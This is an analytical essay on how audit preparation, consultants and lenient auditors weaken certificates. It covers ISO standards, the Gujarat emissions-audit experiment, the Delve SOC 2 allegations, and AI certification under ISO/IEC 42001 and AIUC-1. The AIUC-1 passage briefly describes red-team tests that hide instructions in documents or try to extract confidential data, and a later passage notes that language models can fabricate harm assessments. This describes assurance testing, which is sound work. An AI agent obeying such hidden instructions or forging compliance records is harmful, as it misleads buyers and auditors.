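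The argument against preparation is only that a certificate would be more informative without it. The average result can't settle this, because it could be the same whether preparation helped or hurt. Suppose 80% of the certified American workplaces had used a consultant. If injuries fell by 17.5% at those workplaces and by 30% at the rest, the published average would be 20%. It would also be 20% if injuries fell by 22.5% with a consultant and by 10% without one. Consultants would look harmful in the first case and helpful in the second.

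Jia and Chen, in *OHSAS 18001 and Economic Sustainability*, found that early adopters of the safety standard made additional financial gains from the second to the fourth year after adoption, while late adopters gained only in the year of preparation. One would expect this pattern if late adopters worked hard for the audit and then relaxed, perhaps with help from consultants who by then knew what auditors would ask.

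Other explanations are at least as plausible. Early adopters may have cared more about safety, or may have gained an advantage over competitors that disappeared once everyone had the certificate. Firms also spend the preparation year getting ready whether or not they pay for help. Profits are a poor guide to whether people still follow the safety procedures.

The comparison groups in these studies also combine firms that failed the audit with firms that never applied, so the studies can't show how often safe and unsafe applicants pass, with or without a consultant.

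Researchers could partly answer this question with data much like those they already have. Viswanathan and colleagues obtained their certification records from the certifiers, whose auditors could note whether a consultant had written the client's procedures. Researchers could then link these notes to injury records and test whether injuries fell as much after certification at workplaces that bought their procedures as at those that wrote their own. Firms choose consultants for different reasons, so the comparison would need the same careful matching as before.

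## Auditors who depend on the client or the consultant

An auditor who recorded which clients had bought their procedures would help researchers but might annoy the clients, who pay for the audit. Premise 4, that auditors miss cosmetic preparation, could be true because they can't see it or because they see it and let it pass. More skilled auditors would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

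### What an honest auditor can miss

If the supplier's engineers skip the harm assessment before one release in five, an auditor who asks for the records of five releases picked at random has a 33% chance of finding them all in order. Checking ten would cut that to 11%. But if the supplier chooses which records to show, and a consultant has told it which ones look best, the auditor may find nothing wrong however many they read.

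Auditors can also check records more quickly than they can check the work itself. For *Indépendance des auditeurs et enjeux éthiques de la certification*, Dogui (2013) interviewed 36 Canadian practitioners involved in ISO 14001 audits, including auditors, consultants, accreditation inspectors and corporate environmental managers. The audits they described dealt mainly with procedures and tended to neglect whether the client's practices had improved. Auditors also interpreted the standard rather flexibly.

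The auditors Mil-Homens interviewed in 2006 and 2007 made similar complaints about their colleagues. One described auditors who find misspelled words in a document and then spend much of the visit discussing how the client should take better care of its documents.

Some auditors know too little about the subject to notice what a client has left out. One certification body decided to qualify all its car industry auditors for environmental audits, though many had little or no environmental background. This saved clients money, because one auditor could do both audits. But an auditor at that certifier told Mil-Homens that these colleagues could check whether a client had listed its environmental impacts, but were unlikely to notice any that were missing. Similarly, an auditor who knows management systems but not lending could confirm that the bank's supplier keeps a list of possible harms without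 noticing that unfair rejections aren't on it.

Lack of time or expertise can't explain every case, though. Another auditor took over a large international client that had held certificates to two standards for seven years. The client's manuals were copies of the standards, with the company's name in place of the word "organization". Several auditors must have seen those manuals, and they didn't need environmental training to recognise the text of the standard they were auditing against.

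### What strictness costs the auditor

Suppose a certification body makes $4,000 a year from a client that would normally stay for another six years, and recording a serious nonconformity raises the chance of losing that client by ten percentage points. Recording it then costs the certifier $2,400 on average. If a consultant sends the certifier 15 such clients and might take them all elsewhere, a ten-point rise in the chance of losing them costs $36,000 on average. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why an auditor might worry more about upsetting a consultant than about upsetting a single client.

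A lenient certifier also risks being caught and punished by its accreditation body. One interviewee thought the American accreditor was reluctant to suspend certifiers because they can appeal and the process takes a lot of work.

Most of the auditors Mil-Homens interviewed said their certification bodies fully supported thorough audits, and one said a certifier had told its auditors to stop grading softly. A few said they felt pressure to keep clients happy. One auditor who had been fired twice had decided to be friendlier and now recorded only the more important nonconformities. Another had turned down bribes. A client's consultant phoned one auditor to say the client might let its certificate lapse, which the auditor took as a threat.

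Auditors can be lenient for reasons other than fear. They often have to review the client's corrections after the audit, usually for no extra pay, so every nonconformity adds to their work. Auditors who trust a client may also mention a problem in conversation and leave it out of the report, or write it up as an opportunity for improvement. At a meeting of auditors, one interviewee asked who had recorded a nonconformity in the past six months, and nobody raised a hand. Two had recorded one in the past year.

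Price competition can make audits worse even if each auditor is conscientious. Interviewees complained that rivals quoted two and a half days for a three-day audit, or charged $1,000 a day when others charged $1,800. A client that wants only the certificate has little reason to pay for the extra half day.

Certifiers also disagree about what the standard requires. One consultant routinely sent sample questions about it to five or six accredited certifiers before helping a client choose one, and got different answers. A consultant could use these answers to find a competent auditor or a lenient one. Some clients let their consultant choose the certifier and handle the negotiations, so the auditor may depend on the consultant whose work is under review. Neither set of interviews shows how often consultants choose certifiers for their leniency.

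Dogui's practitioners were more comfortable with the system. Most thought it legitimate for the client to pay, and said that contracts, codes of ethics and keeping auditors out of fee negotiations protected independence. Yet auditors often adapted their behaviour to the client's size and economic situation. No formal rule limited how long an auditor could stay with a client, so the client usually decided. An auditor who stays for years understands the client's system better but may stop questioning it. Dogui suggests changing auditors after six years.

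Both groups of interviewees had a stake in what they told the researchers. People who earn their living from audits have reason to say that audits are independent, and Dogui warns that this kind of bias affected the answers. The stories of misconduct are also suspect. Mil-Homens found that many of them were rumour, and that auditors thought well of their own work but questioned everyone else's. The most believable testimony is from people who admitted something unflattering about themselves, such as the auditor who became friendlier after losing two jobs.

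The interviews also include clients who want a strict audit, some of whom were unhappy when auditors found too little. Mil-Homens cites a report that Rolls-Royce was sending its own staff to shadow its auditors after noticing how much their assessments differed. A supplier like that gives its certifier a commercial reason to be strict, but the bank can't tell from the certificate whether its supplier is one of these.

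### Which auditors report more violations

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, tested some of these suspicions on records of nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. The audits checked working conditions for large buyers. They weren't ISO certification audits, but they had the same weakness, since an outsider relied on what the auditor chose to report.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. The finding about returning auditors fits Dogui's worry about familiarity. Improvements at the factory would not explain it, because a new auditor would also find the problems fixed.

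The researchers didn't assign auditors or payment at random, and the factories whose buyers paid may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The effect of training still suggests that inability and unwillingness both matter. The bank could address both by sending its own well-trained auditor, but a small bank with 200 suppliers can't audit each of them.

### Where preparation becomes fabrication

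Cosmetic preparation can be legal and produce only true documents, whereas fabrication means creating records of events that never happened, such as minutes of a meeting nobody held.

Software firms and consultants supply templates for both policies and records. A client that signs a template policy unchanged, such as one requiring engineers to assess harms before each release, makes a commitment it can still keep. But a completed assessment dated 3 March is false if nobody did it, even if the engineers do one in April. A template for minutes is harmless if the client holds the meeting and writes down what people said, but signing the sample text as the record is fabrication.

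A client can also skip the audit and forge the certificate. Mil-Homens quotes two posts from an auditors' forum in May 2008. The first writer had audited a supplier in Shenzhen, China, that held an ISO 9001 certificate, but its whole system was a few scribbled documents that nobody there knew about. The second had met a company owner who admitted having a forged certificate and said many competitors had one too.

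Two forum posts can't show how common either problem was in China or elsewhere. The two problems need different checks. Searching the CertSearch database would expose the forger, but the Shenzhen supplier would pass that check if an accredited certifier had issued its certificate.

### The Delve allegations

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 and later valued at $300 million, sells software that prepares companies for security audits, mainly SOC 2 and the information security standard ISO 27001. In March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company had, on a large scale, supplied fake evidence and written the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then signed without checking. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client.

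The main evidence is a set of documents linked from a spreadsheet that was open to the public in December 2025. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them, many still in draft. The table compares the main allegations with Delve's answers, most of which come from its *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| Allegation | Evidence offered | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The reports share one template | One sentence about security software appears in 493 of the 494 | Shared frameworks lead to shared wording, and auditors supply the templates |
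| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | Some drafts contain test results although the client hasn't yet described its own system | Licensed auditors test the controls independently and alone issue final reports |
| Clients adopt fake evidence | The software offers ready-made board minutes and risk assessments | These are starting points that clients must review and change |
| Audit firms sign without checking | One client's final report matches its draft except for a digital signature | The firms are independent, accredited and used across the industry |

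Shared wording proves little by itself, because companies of the same kind face the same criteria and an auditor can reasonably reuse a description of a firewall. The test results are harder to explain. Of the 494 reports, 259 were Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period, here three months. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that no client had reported a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

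If each of the 259 companies independently had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, which is generous for young software firms, the chance that none lost a customer would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million. So if the count is right, at least some of these statements were probably false when someone typed them into the drafts.

However, the auditors may have signed something different from the drafts. Delve says the client edits a draft, and the auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Putting provisional conclusions in a draft would be strange, but harmless if the auditors replaced them after testing. DeepDelver anticipated this defence, compared drafts with published reports, and found no differences in wording. But the comparison names only a few companies, and the wording could also be identical because the auditor tested everything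 and agreed with the draft. The auditors' working papers would settle the question, since they should show who tested what and when.

DeepDelver, writing as a client of Delve, says the sales team quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 package, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001. The team also said that no client had ever failed an audit. DeepDelver admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and then sent those claims to its customers. This admission reflects badly on DeepDelver's own company, so it deserves more weight than the writer's guesses about what Delve's staff intended.

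Many customers who received the report never looked at it. Others asked to see the latest risk assessment or the report from a penetration test, in which a specialist tries to break into the client's systems. The company had never had such a test, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly. The bank could find problems the way those customers did, by asking for a specific piece of work.

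### Replies, and action so far

Delve first responded with a full denial and repeated that it neither fakes evidence nor signs audit reports. In a later reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologized but also made a counter-accusation. He said the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. He said it was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping any automation that touched audits, and offering all active customers free new audits and penetration tests. It would also make clear that its templates for policies, board meetings and risk assessments were only starting points.

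None of this is an admission of fraud. A company might stop automating audits because the automation had replaced the auditors' judgement, or because its customers were frightened. The results of the new audits would be better evidence than either side's statements, especially if the auditors had no previous connection to Delve and the company published how many clients had the controls described in their first reports.

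Kaushik also said the evidence pointed to a malicious attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and copied internal data for a smear campaign. If that is true, readers have reason to doubt the writer's motives and choice of examples. It doesn't change what the leaked reports contain, and Kaushik describes the spreadsheet as the company's own.

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, cut ties with it. Delve co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech. Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Garry Tan, the accelerator's chief executive, said Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. An investor can lose trust in a founder for many reasons, so the split doesn't establish whether the audits were sound.

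The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, has responded more cautiously. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* quotes a notice about allegations against a compliance vendor, in which the institute promised to act against members if auditors turned out to have broken professional standards, worked without a licence or stayed out of peer review, in which other accountants check a firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that the institute has also issued guidance for peer reviewers on finding risks in SOC 2 work, which firms now do much more of.

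A new accounting firm can sell reports for some time before its first peer review is due, so a firm that plans to sign anything could do a lot of business before then. Lema has a reason to stress this danger because it sells security products to companies that worry about their suppliers, but the danger follows from the timing of the reviews.

Lawsuits have also begun, though not necessarily over the audits. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames a data breach at Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, on the company's trust in a compliance start-up, and counts five lawsuits in seven days. In a class action filed in California on 1 April 2026, the plaintiff claims that Mercor failed to maintain basic security. A court could decide that claim without considering who wrote an audit report. The more practical warning for the bank is that companies that relied on flawed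 certifications may themselves be liable, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out.

### What this means for honest preparers

If the allegations are true, they describe something worse than cosmetic preparation. A consultant who coaches staff for an interview assumes that the auditor will hold one. If the auditor just signs a finished report, even a hopeless supplier passes without coaching. Good and bad suppliers are then equally likely to pass, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't help outsiders tell them apart.

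Clients of such an auditor may still have good security. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, Scape, a Delve customer, says its security controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the question is whether anyone properly verified them. Scape may well be right, but its customers can't tell from the audit report. A careful company that bought a worthless audit would need to pay for another to show that it had been careful.

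One company's leaked files also can't show how other software firms and consultants behave. A preparation firm that writes procedures and collects records may do a lot of cosmetic work or none, but an auditor it has no influence over can still refuse to sign off. An honest firm has to charge enough to cover real work, so if buyers accept any SOC 2 report, a supplier that wants the cheapest one will go to a competitor that skips the work.

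Suppose one auditor in ten passes every client, and the others pass 80% of sound clients and 20% of unsound ones, as in the earlier example without preparation. If clients choose auditors at random, the pass rates are 82% and 28%, and the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 2.9. But unsound clients have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. If 30% of them find one, compared with 5% of sound clients, the ratio drops to about 1.8. The bank would then be right to trust every report less, including those from strict auditors, unless it knows which auditors are strict.

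### When one seller offers the software and the audit

Delve's customers could bring their own auditor or pick one from its network. DeepDelver estimates that over 99% of them used one of two audit firms in the six months before the article. If that is right, the two firms depended on Delve as a certifier depends on a consultant with 15 clients, but on a larger scale, since Delve says it has more than 1,700 customers. An auditor that failed many of these customers would risk losing most of its business, even if no individual customer complained.

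Some companies sell both the preparation software and the audit, sometimes through a related accounting firm. A reasonable argument for this is that an auditor with direct access to the software can examine data as the client's systems produce them, whereas an outside auditor may get screenshots the client has chosen. The combined service also costs less to run, which matters to a supplier with ten employees.

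A company that audits the customers of its own compliance software has two reasons to pass them. If a client left, the company would lose the software subscription as well as the audit fee, and a bad audit result would reflect badly on the software. The auditor may also have to judge a policy based on a template that colleagues wrote. ISO's impartiality rules forbid certifiers to offer management-system consultancy. SOC 2 auditors follow the AICPA's rules, which require them to be independent in fact and appearance and forbid them to take on the client's management responsibilities. Whether supplying software amounts to taking on those responsibilities depends on what the software does. Storing records probably doesn't, but deciding which controls the client needs comes much closer to doing management's job.

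*The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), an August press release from RISCPoint, compares the SOC 2 market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in compliance and gains from criticism of its competitors, but the comparison is useful here. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. American law has since barred the auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services, but the clients still pay for the audits.

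### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. It requires highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as the bank's supplier does. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a lottery to pick about half of 473 plants and worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for them.

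For those plants, the regulator assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor threaten to withhold the fee. Independent technical staff revisited some of the plants, without warning the auditors which ones, and measured the same pollutants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the re-check readings. The other plants stayed under the old system.

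Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which measurement error would not easily explain. Even if auditors never failed a plant that met the limit, they must have passed about 88% of the plants that broke it. Compliant plants were therefore only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as plants over the limit (a likelihood ratio of 1.1).

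The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If that held for particulates and clean plants still passed, the ratio would rise to nearly 6. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution from plants under the new system also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up.

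The lottery makes this much stronger evidence than the interviews or the supply-chain records, because plants with honest managers were equally likely to end up under either system. But the researchers changed several things together, so the results can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without the re-checks. An accreditation body that wanted to copy only the cheapest part couldn't use these results to predict how well it would work.

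The arrangement also needs someone who can impose it. The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, and the regulator could punish plants that polluted heavily. If one ISO certification body assigned auditors by lottery and reported everything they found, its less confident clients could move to a competitor. An accreditation body could prevent this by putting all its certifiers under the same rules, or a few very large buyers could refuse certificates issued under other rules. Funding might be easier, since clients could pay the same fees into a common fund.

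An auditor's work is harder to verify when the audit covers a management system than when it measures emissions from a chimney. Two people with the right equipment should get similar readings from the same smoke, but competent auditors visiting the same supplier can interview different engineers and disagree in good faith. Paying auditors a bonus when their findings agree could therefore lead them to check whatever their colleagues find easiest to check, probably the documents.

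The reform also wouldn't help much with problems an honest auditor can't see. The auditors in Gujarat could find the pollution with the instruments they already had, and mainly needed a reason to report it. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of the client would report a skipped harm assessment, but might still look at only five releases and miss skipped assessments in the others.

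## What AI certificates cover and who prepares companies for them

The auditors in Gujarat could compare their readings with a legal limit, but an auditor certifying an AI supplier against ISO/IEC 42001 has no such limit, because the standard sets no maximum for how often a loan tool may be wrong or how much harm a model could do. ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 leave performance levels to the organisation in much the same way. This supports premise 5, that AI certification shares the conditions under which preparation makes a certificate less informative. However, AI also differs from quality and environmental management in ways that could speed up or slow down that loss of information.

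### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The company starts by choosing the scope, meaning the AI systems, teams and locations that the management system will cover. *ISO 42001 Implementation*, a guide for clients from the consultancy Certify Consulting, lists the decisions involved, such as whether to include systems still in development and AI bought as a service. A supplier with a loan tool and a marketing chatbot might try to certify only the chatbot. A certification body may object to a very narrow scope, but the bank should still read the scope statement first.

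Top management then adopts an AI policy and sets measurable objectives. The company needs a method for finding AI risks, and it decides whether to accept, reduce, transfer or avoid each one. It also assesses how its systems could affect people and society. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with other suppliers. The company states which of these it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. It must also audit itself and hold a management review before the certifier arrives.

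An auditor can find many faults in such a system, such as a release without a harm assessment or an engineer who has never heard of the policy. But the company sets the system's objectives. Certify Consulting suggests five example objectives: finish risk assessments for all AI systems in use within 90 days, train all development staff, introduce bias monitoring, hold quarterly reviews, and pass the certification audit with no critical findings. A supplier could meet all five while its loan tool became less fair to applicants.

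The standard also doesn't tell a company how to build a model or which algorithm to use, as ISO QSL's *What is ISO 42001 certification, and who needs it?* (2026) explains. Certification doesn't endorse any particular AI system or model, according to Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services*.

Suppose a public health agency wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. One developer lists this as a risk, asks the model 50 questions about virology, records the danger as low and has its managers approve the assessment. Another spends months testing the model with biologists, finds that it gives real help, adds a filter and records the remaining risk as acceptable. Both developers followed a documented method, and both could get the certificate. The agency can't tell from the certificate how thoroughly either developer tested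 its model or what it learned.

Some developers of very capable models hold the certificate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had one. The certificate is evidence about how the company manages its AI work, but someone who wants to know what a Claude model can do needs test results for that model.

### New auditors for a new standard

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rulebook for certifiers, including what auditors need to know. Linford & Company bases its process on both and uses a client's application to work out what technical expertise the job needs.

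ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that received its own accreditation in May 2025. The first certifiers therefore started work before ISO had published its competence requirements for them. New firms are still entering the market. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports one accreditation from July 2026, and Linford & Company advertises certification although it isn't yet accredited to provide it.

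Linford & Company is accredited for information security, and Sensiba also does security audits. Their experience is useful because security and AI management systems overlap in areas such as internal audit and incident response. It may be less useful for judging whether a list of AI risks is complete. Judging completeness was also the weak point of the car industry auditors whose certifier qualified them for environmental audits.

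### What preparers sell

Advertisements are good evidence of which services companies can buy, but not of how well those services work. Certify Consulting sells a ten-step programme that runs from the first gap analysis to the certificate. It expects most clients to need six to nine months, or four to six if they already hold a certificate such as ISO 9001. ISO QSL offers to guide a company through the process "in as little as eight weeks", and says some clients may benefit from a test audit.

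Eight weeks may be enough to write the documents, especially for a small company that already has another ISO certificate, but it is very little time to show that anyone uses them. A supplier that updates its loan tool once a quarter would, on average, release fewer than one update in that time. The auditor might find one perfect harm assessment, or no release to check, and would have to rely mostly on the procedure and on what the engineers say they intend to do. UNIDO doubted that companies in Asia could build an effective quality system even in six months.

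Neither consultancy openly offers to get a company certified without the practices its documents describe. ISO QSL tells clients that their documents must describe how they really work, "warts and all". Certify Consulting warns against "shelfware", documents that nobody uses, and says experienced auditors can spot it. It also describes the internal audit as a dress rehearsal for the certification audit. Like a mock audit, this rehearsal could improve a company's work or just its records.

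Certification bodies also sell help with audit preparation. BSI's *AI management system certification ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) describes an optional assessment before the formal audit, in which BSI looks for gaps and explains what type of evidence it will accept. The impartiality rules allow this as long as the certifier doesn't recommend specific solutions. Knowing what evidence counts would help both a careful supplier with poor notes and one that has never assessed any harms.

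Auditors and the people who prepare companies for audits can have the same training. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* offers one credential for people who lead audits and another for people who lead implementation. Shared training should reduce misunderstandings about what the standard means, but it also makes the auditor's questions easier to predict.

### What a 100% pass rate can mean

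Certify Consulting advertises that all its clients pass the first time, across more than 200 certification projects. It doesn't say how many of these projects were for ISO/IEC 42001. Many were probably for other standards, because the firm claims over eight years of experience with ISO/IEC 42001, which is only three years old.

A 100% pass rate could mean that the consultancy is good at its job, either getting every client to adopt the practice or persuading those that aren't ready to postpone the audit. It could also mean that auditors pass nearly everyone. Suppose 20 of the 200 clients still lacked the practice on the day of the audit. If auditors had even a 20% chance of catching each one, all 20 would pass only about 1% of the time. So either very few clients lacked the practice when they were audited or the auditors hardly ever noticed, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

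Certify Consulting explains that an auditor can recommend certification despite minor nonconformities if the client has an acceptable plan to correct them. A company that passes on its first attempt may therefore still have a fair number of problems.

It would help to know how other applicants do. If companies that prepared on their own passed 70% of the time, the audit would be rejecting some applicants, and the consultancy's record would look impressive, though careful choice of clients might explain part of it. If they passed 99% of the time, hiring the consultancy would make little difference. The certificate would then be nearly worthless to the bank too, unless almost every company that applied was already sound. Certification bodies could help buyers by publishing how many first audits find a major nonconformity.

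### The AICPA and AIUC certification

In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2, announced a joint certification with a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or making purchases. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a combination of SOC 2, the kind of report at issue in the Delve allegations, and AIUC-1, a standard for agents that AIUC launched in 2025.

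AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, and many of them concern how the agent behaves. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies and technical safeguards and help the client close them. AIUC then runs tests based on real threats. Testers might hide instructions in a document to see whether the agent obeys them, or try to get it to reveal confidential data. Afterward, a separate auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the client conforms to the standard. Schellman was the first firm to do these audits.

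Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the auditor returns once a year and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents.

Tests like these leave less room for cosmetic preparation. Coaching the engineers doesn't stop an agent from leaking data, so a client that wants to pass usually has to change the agent. The change may be shallow, for instance if it blocks only the exact attacks in the test.

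Consultants nevertheless sell preparation for AIUC-1 too. The Trust Architects promise to take a client from kickoff to a finished audit in 90 days. They draft policies with AI and have experts review them, run a mock audit, and sit beside the client in audit interviews. This help could matter because clients can satisfy some of the controls with documents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists one such control, to "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse. For the same reason, Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the controls on safety and society. The public health agency is asking about this kind of misuse, so it might learn little more from AIUC-1 than from ISO/IEC 42001.

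Zeltser's main concern is how many jobs AIUC does. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance for certified agents. Impartiality rules bar an ISO certification body from helping a client write its policies and then certifying the result. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor of AIUC-1 and doesn't give advice, but AIUC authorizes it to do the audits.

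AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents went wrong. This is a serious argument, since in the ISO system nobody who issues or approves a certificate automatically pays when a certified company does harm. But an insurer loses money only when someone makes a claim, and a loan applicant who never learned that the bank's tool had turned them down unfairly would not make one.

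The bank's tool might not fall under AIUC-1, since a program that only scores applications hardly counts as an agent. AIUC-1 doesn't define "agent", so the supplier decides what to submit for audit. Zeltser recommends that buyers ask which agent, model versions and data the audit covered, and request the results of the latest quarterly tests.

Companies can hold several certificates. Fieldguide has ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, but having all three doesn't prove that a supplier is very safe. Suppose an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, as in the earlier example of cosmetic preparation, and a pass on the AIUC-1 tests has a ratio of 3. If passing one audit doesn't make a sound supplier, or an unsound one, more likely to pass the other, the bank can multiply the ratios to get 4.8, which turns even odds into an 83% probability that the supplier is sound. But if every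 supplier that passes the tests could also get the ISO certificate, the certificate adds nothing, and the probability is only 75%. The right figure is probably between the two, particularly if one consultant prepared the supplier for both audits.

### What European law requires

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the law's requirements before selling it, a step called conformity assessment. The Act's high-risk list includes software that judges whether individuals are creditworthy, so the bank's loan tool would normally count if the bank used it for personal loans in the EU. No outside body has to examine the tool, because Article 43 lets the supplier check its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act. The supplier then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

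The Act requires assessment by outside bodies, which it calls notified bodies, mainly in two areas. Suppliers of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must use one unless they have fully applied officially recognised European standards or specifications, in which case they may assess themselves. AI that forms part of a product such as a medical device follows the rules for that product, which often require outside assessment. A supplier that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment, whether a notified body or the supplier carried it out.

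The Act's original 2024 text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit scoring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A bank about to sign a contract should check the current text of the Act before relying on either timetable.

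Firms that prepare companies for certification use the EU AI Act to sell ISO/IEC 42001. Certify Consulting calls the certificate the most practical way to show conformity with the high-risk requirements and mentions fines of up to 35 million euros. The Act allows fines that high only for banned uses of AI. For breaking the rules on high-risk systems, the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Sigman, whose firm also earns money from the standard, is more careful and warns that the certificate doesn't automatically mean compliance with the Act or any other AI law.

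| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Self-assessment under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The company's management of AI | A particular agent and the controls around it | A high-risk system and the supplier's quality management |
| Who examines it | A certification body | AIUC runs the tests and a separate firm does the audit | The supplier |
| Who approves the examiner | An accreditation body, if the certificate is accredited | AIUC | Nobody |
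| How often | Full audit every three years, with annual visits | Tests every quarter and an audit every year | Before sale and after substantial changes |

When a credit-scoring supplier assesses itself, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may be the only time anyone from outside looks at how its engineers work. The bank therefore has some reason to value even a mediocre certificate, as long as it doesn't mistake the certificate for approval of the loan tool.

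### How AI differs from quality and environmental management

AI systems change quickly. A supplier that updates its loan tool every month will release about 12 versions between annual audits. Frequent updates are a reason to favour management-system standards, because a test result applies only to the version tested, while a good procedure for harm assessment applies to every release. But engineers could skip the assessment when they release a version and catch up just before the auditor's visit.

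Evidence of harm is harder to find than for most products. A car maker that buys faulty bolts may find out within weeks. The bank can see which borrowers fail to repay, but not whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Unfair rejections could continue for years without anyone connecting them to skipped harm assessments.

The problem is worse for catastrophes. Suppose each of 20 certified developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. Together, they would cause one every 50 years on average. Researchers could measure the effect of OHSAS 18001 because workplaces often record injuries, but they couldn't compare certified and uncertified AI developers by counting catastrophes.

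Language models also make convincing documents easier to produce. A supplier that has never assessed a harm can use one to generate a year's worth of assessments, each with its own plausible details. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, easier falsification weakens even the best possible test. Auditors can also use language models, for example to compare every assessment with the supplier's code and customer complaints, so it isn't obvious which side gains more. Preparers are at a disadvantage for now because few can have sat through enough ISO/IEC 42001 audits to learn which questions auditors tend to skip, but that will change as the market grows.

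The best reason to expect AI certificates to hold up better is that a tester can examine the system itself. For example, a tester can run the same version of a loan tool that customers use on thousands of past applications overnight. Quality inspectors can test bolts too, but they usually damage some and have to assume the rest are similar. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't make much use of this advantage, because its auditors assess how the company manages AI and don't have to measure how well the model performs. Premise 5 is therefore fairly convincing for ISO/IEC 42001, but weaker for the parts of AIUC-1 that rely on technical tests.

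Software development also leaves better records than most work. Development tools usually log the time of each change, and the bank has its own record of when each update arrived. The bank could pick an update from last March and ask for the harm assessment that preceded it, along with the log entry showing when the assessment was written. A supplier that bought a set of templates in April would have to forge an entry or admit that it had no assessment.

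Researchers could use the same records to find out whether certified companies do what their procedures require. The research on internalisation and performance described earlier covers older standards, and none of it measures practice in companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001. A long study is only now becoming possible, since a company that received its certificate in late 2024 will finish its first three-year cycle in late 2027. Such a study should include companies that failed or never applied, and record which companies paid for help.

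## Audits that are hard to rehearse for

An audit resists cosmetic preparation when the easiest way to pass is to actually follow the practice being audited. Suppose the bank wants a harm assessment for every update, and its supplier releases 40 updates a year. If a proper assessment takes a day, the full set takes 40 days. If the supplier chooses which three assessments the auditor reads, it can pass with three days' work. If the auditor picks three of the 40 on the morning of the visit, the supplier needs the full set, because any of them might be picked.

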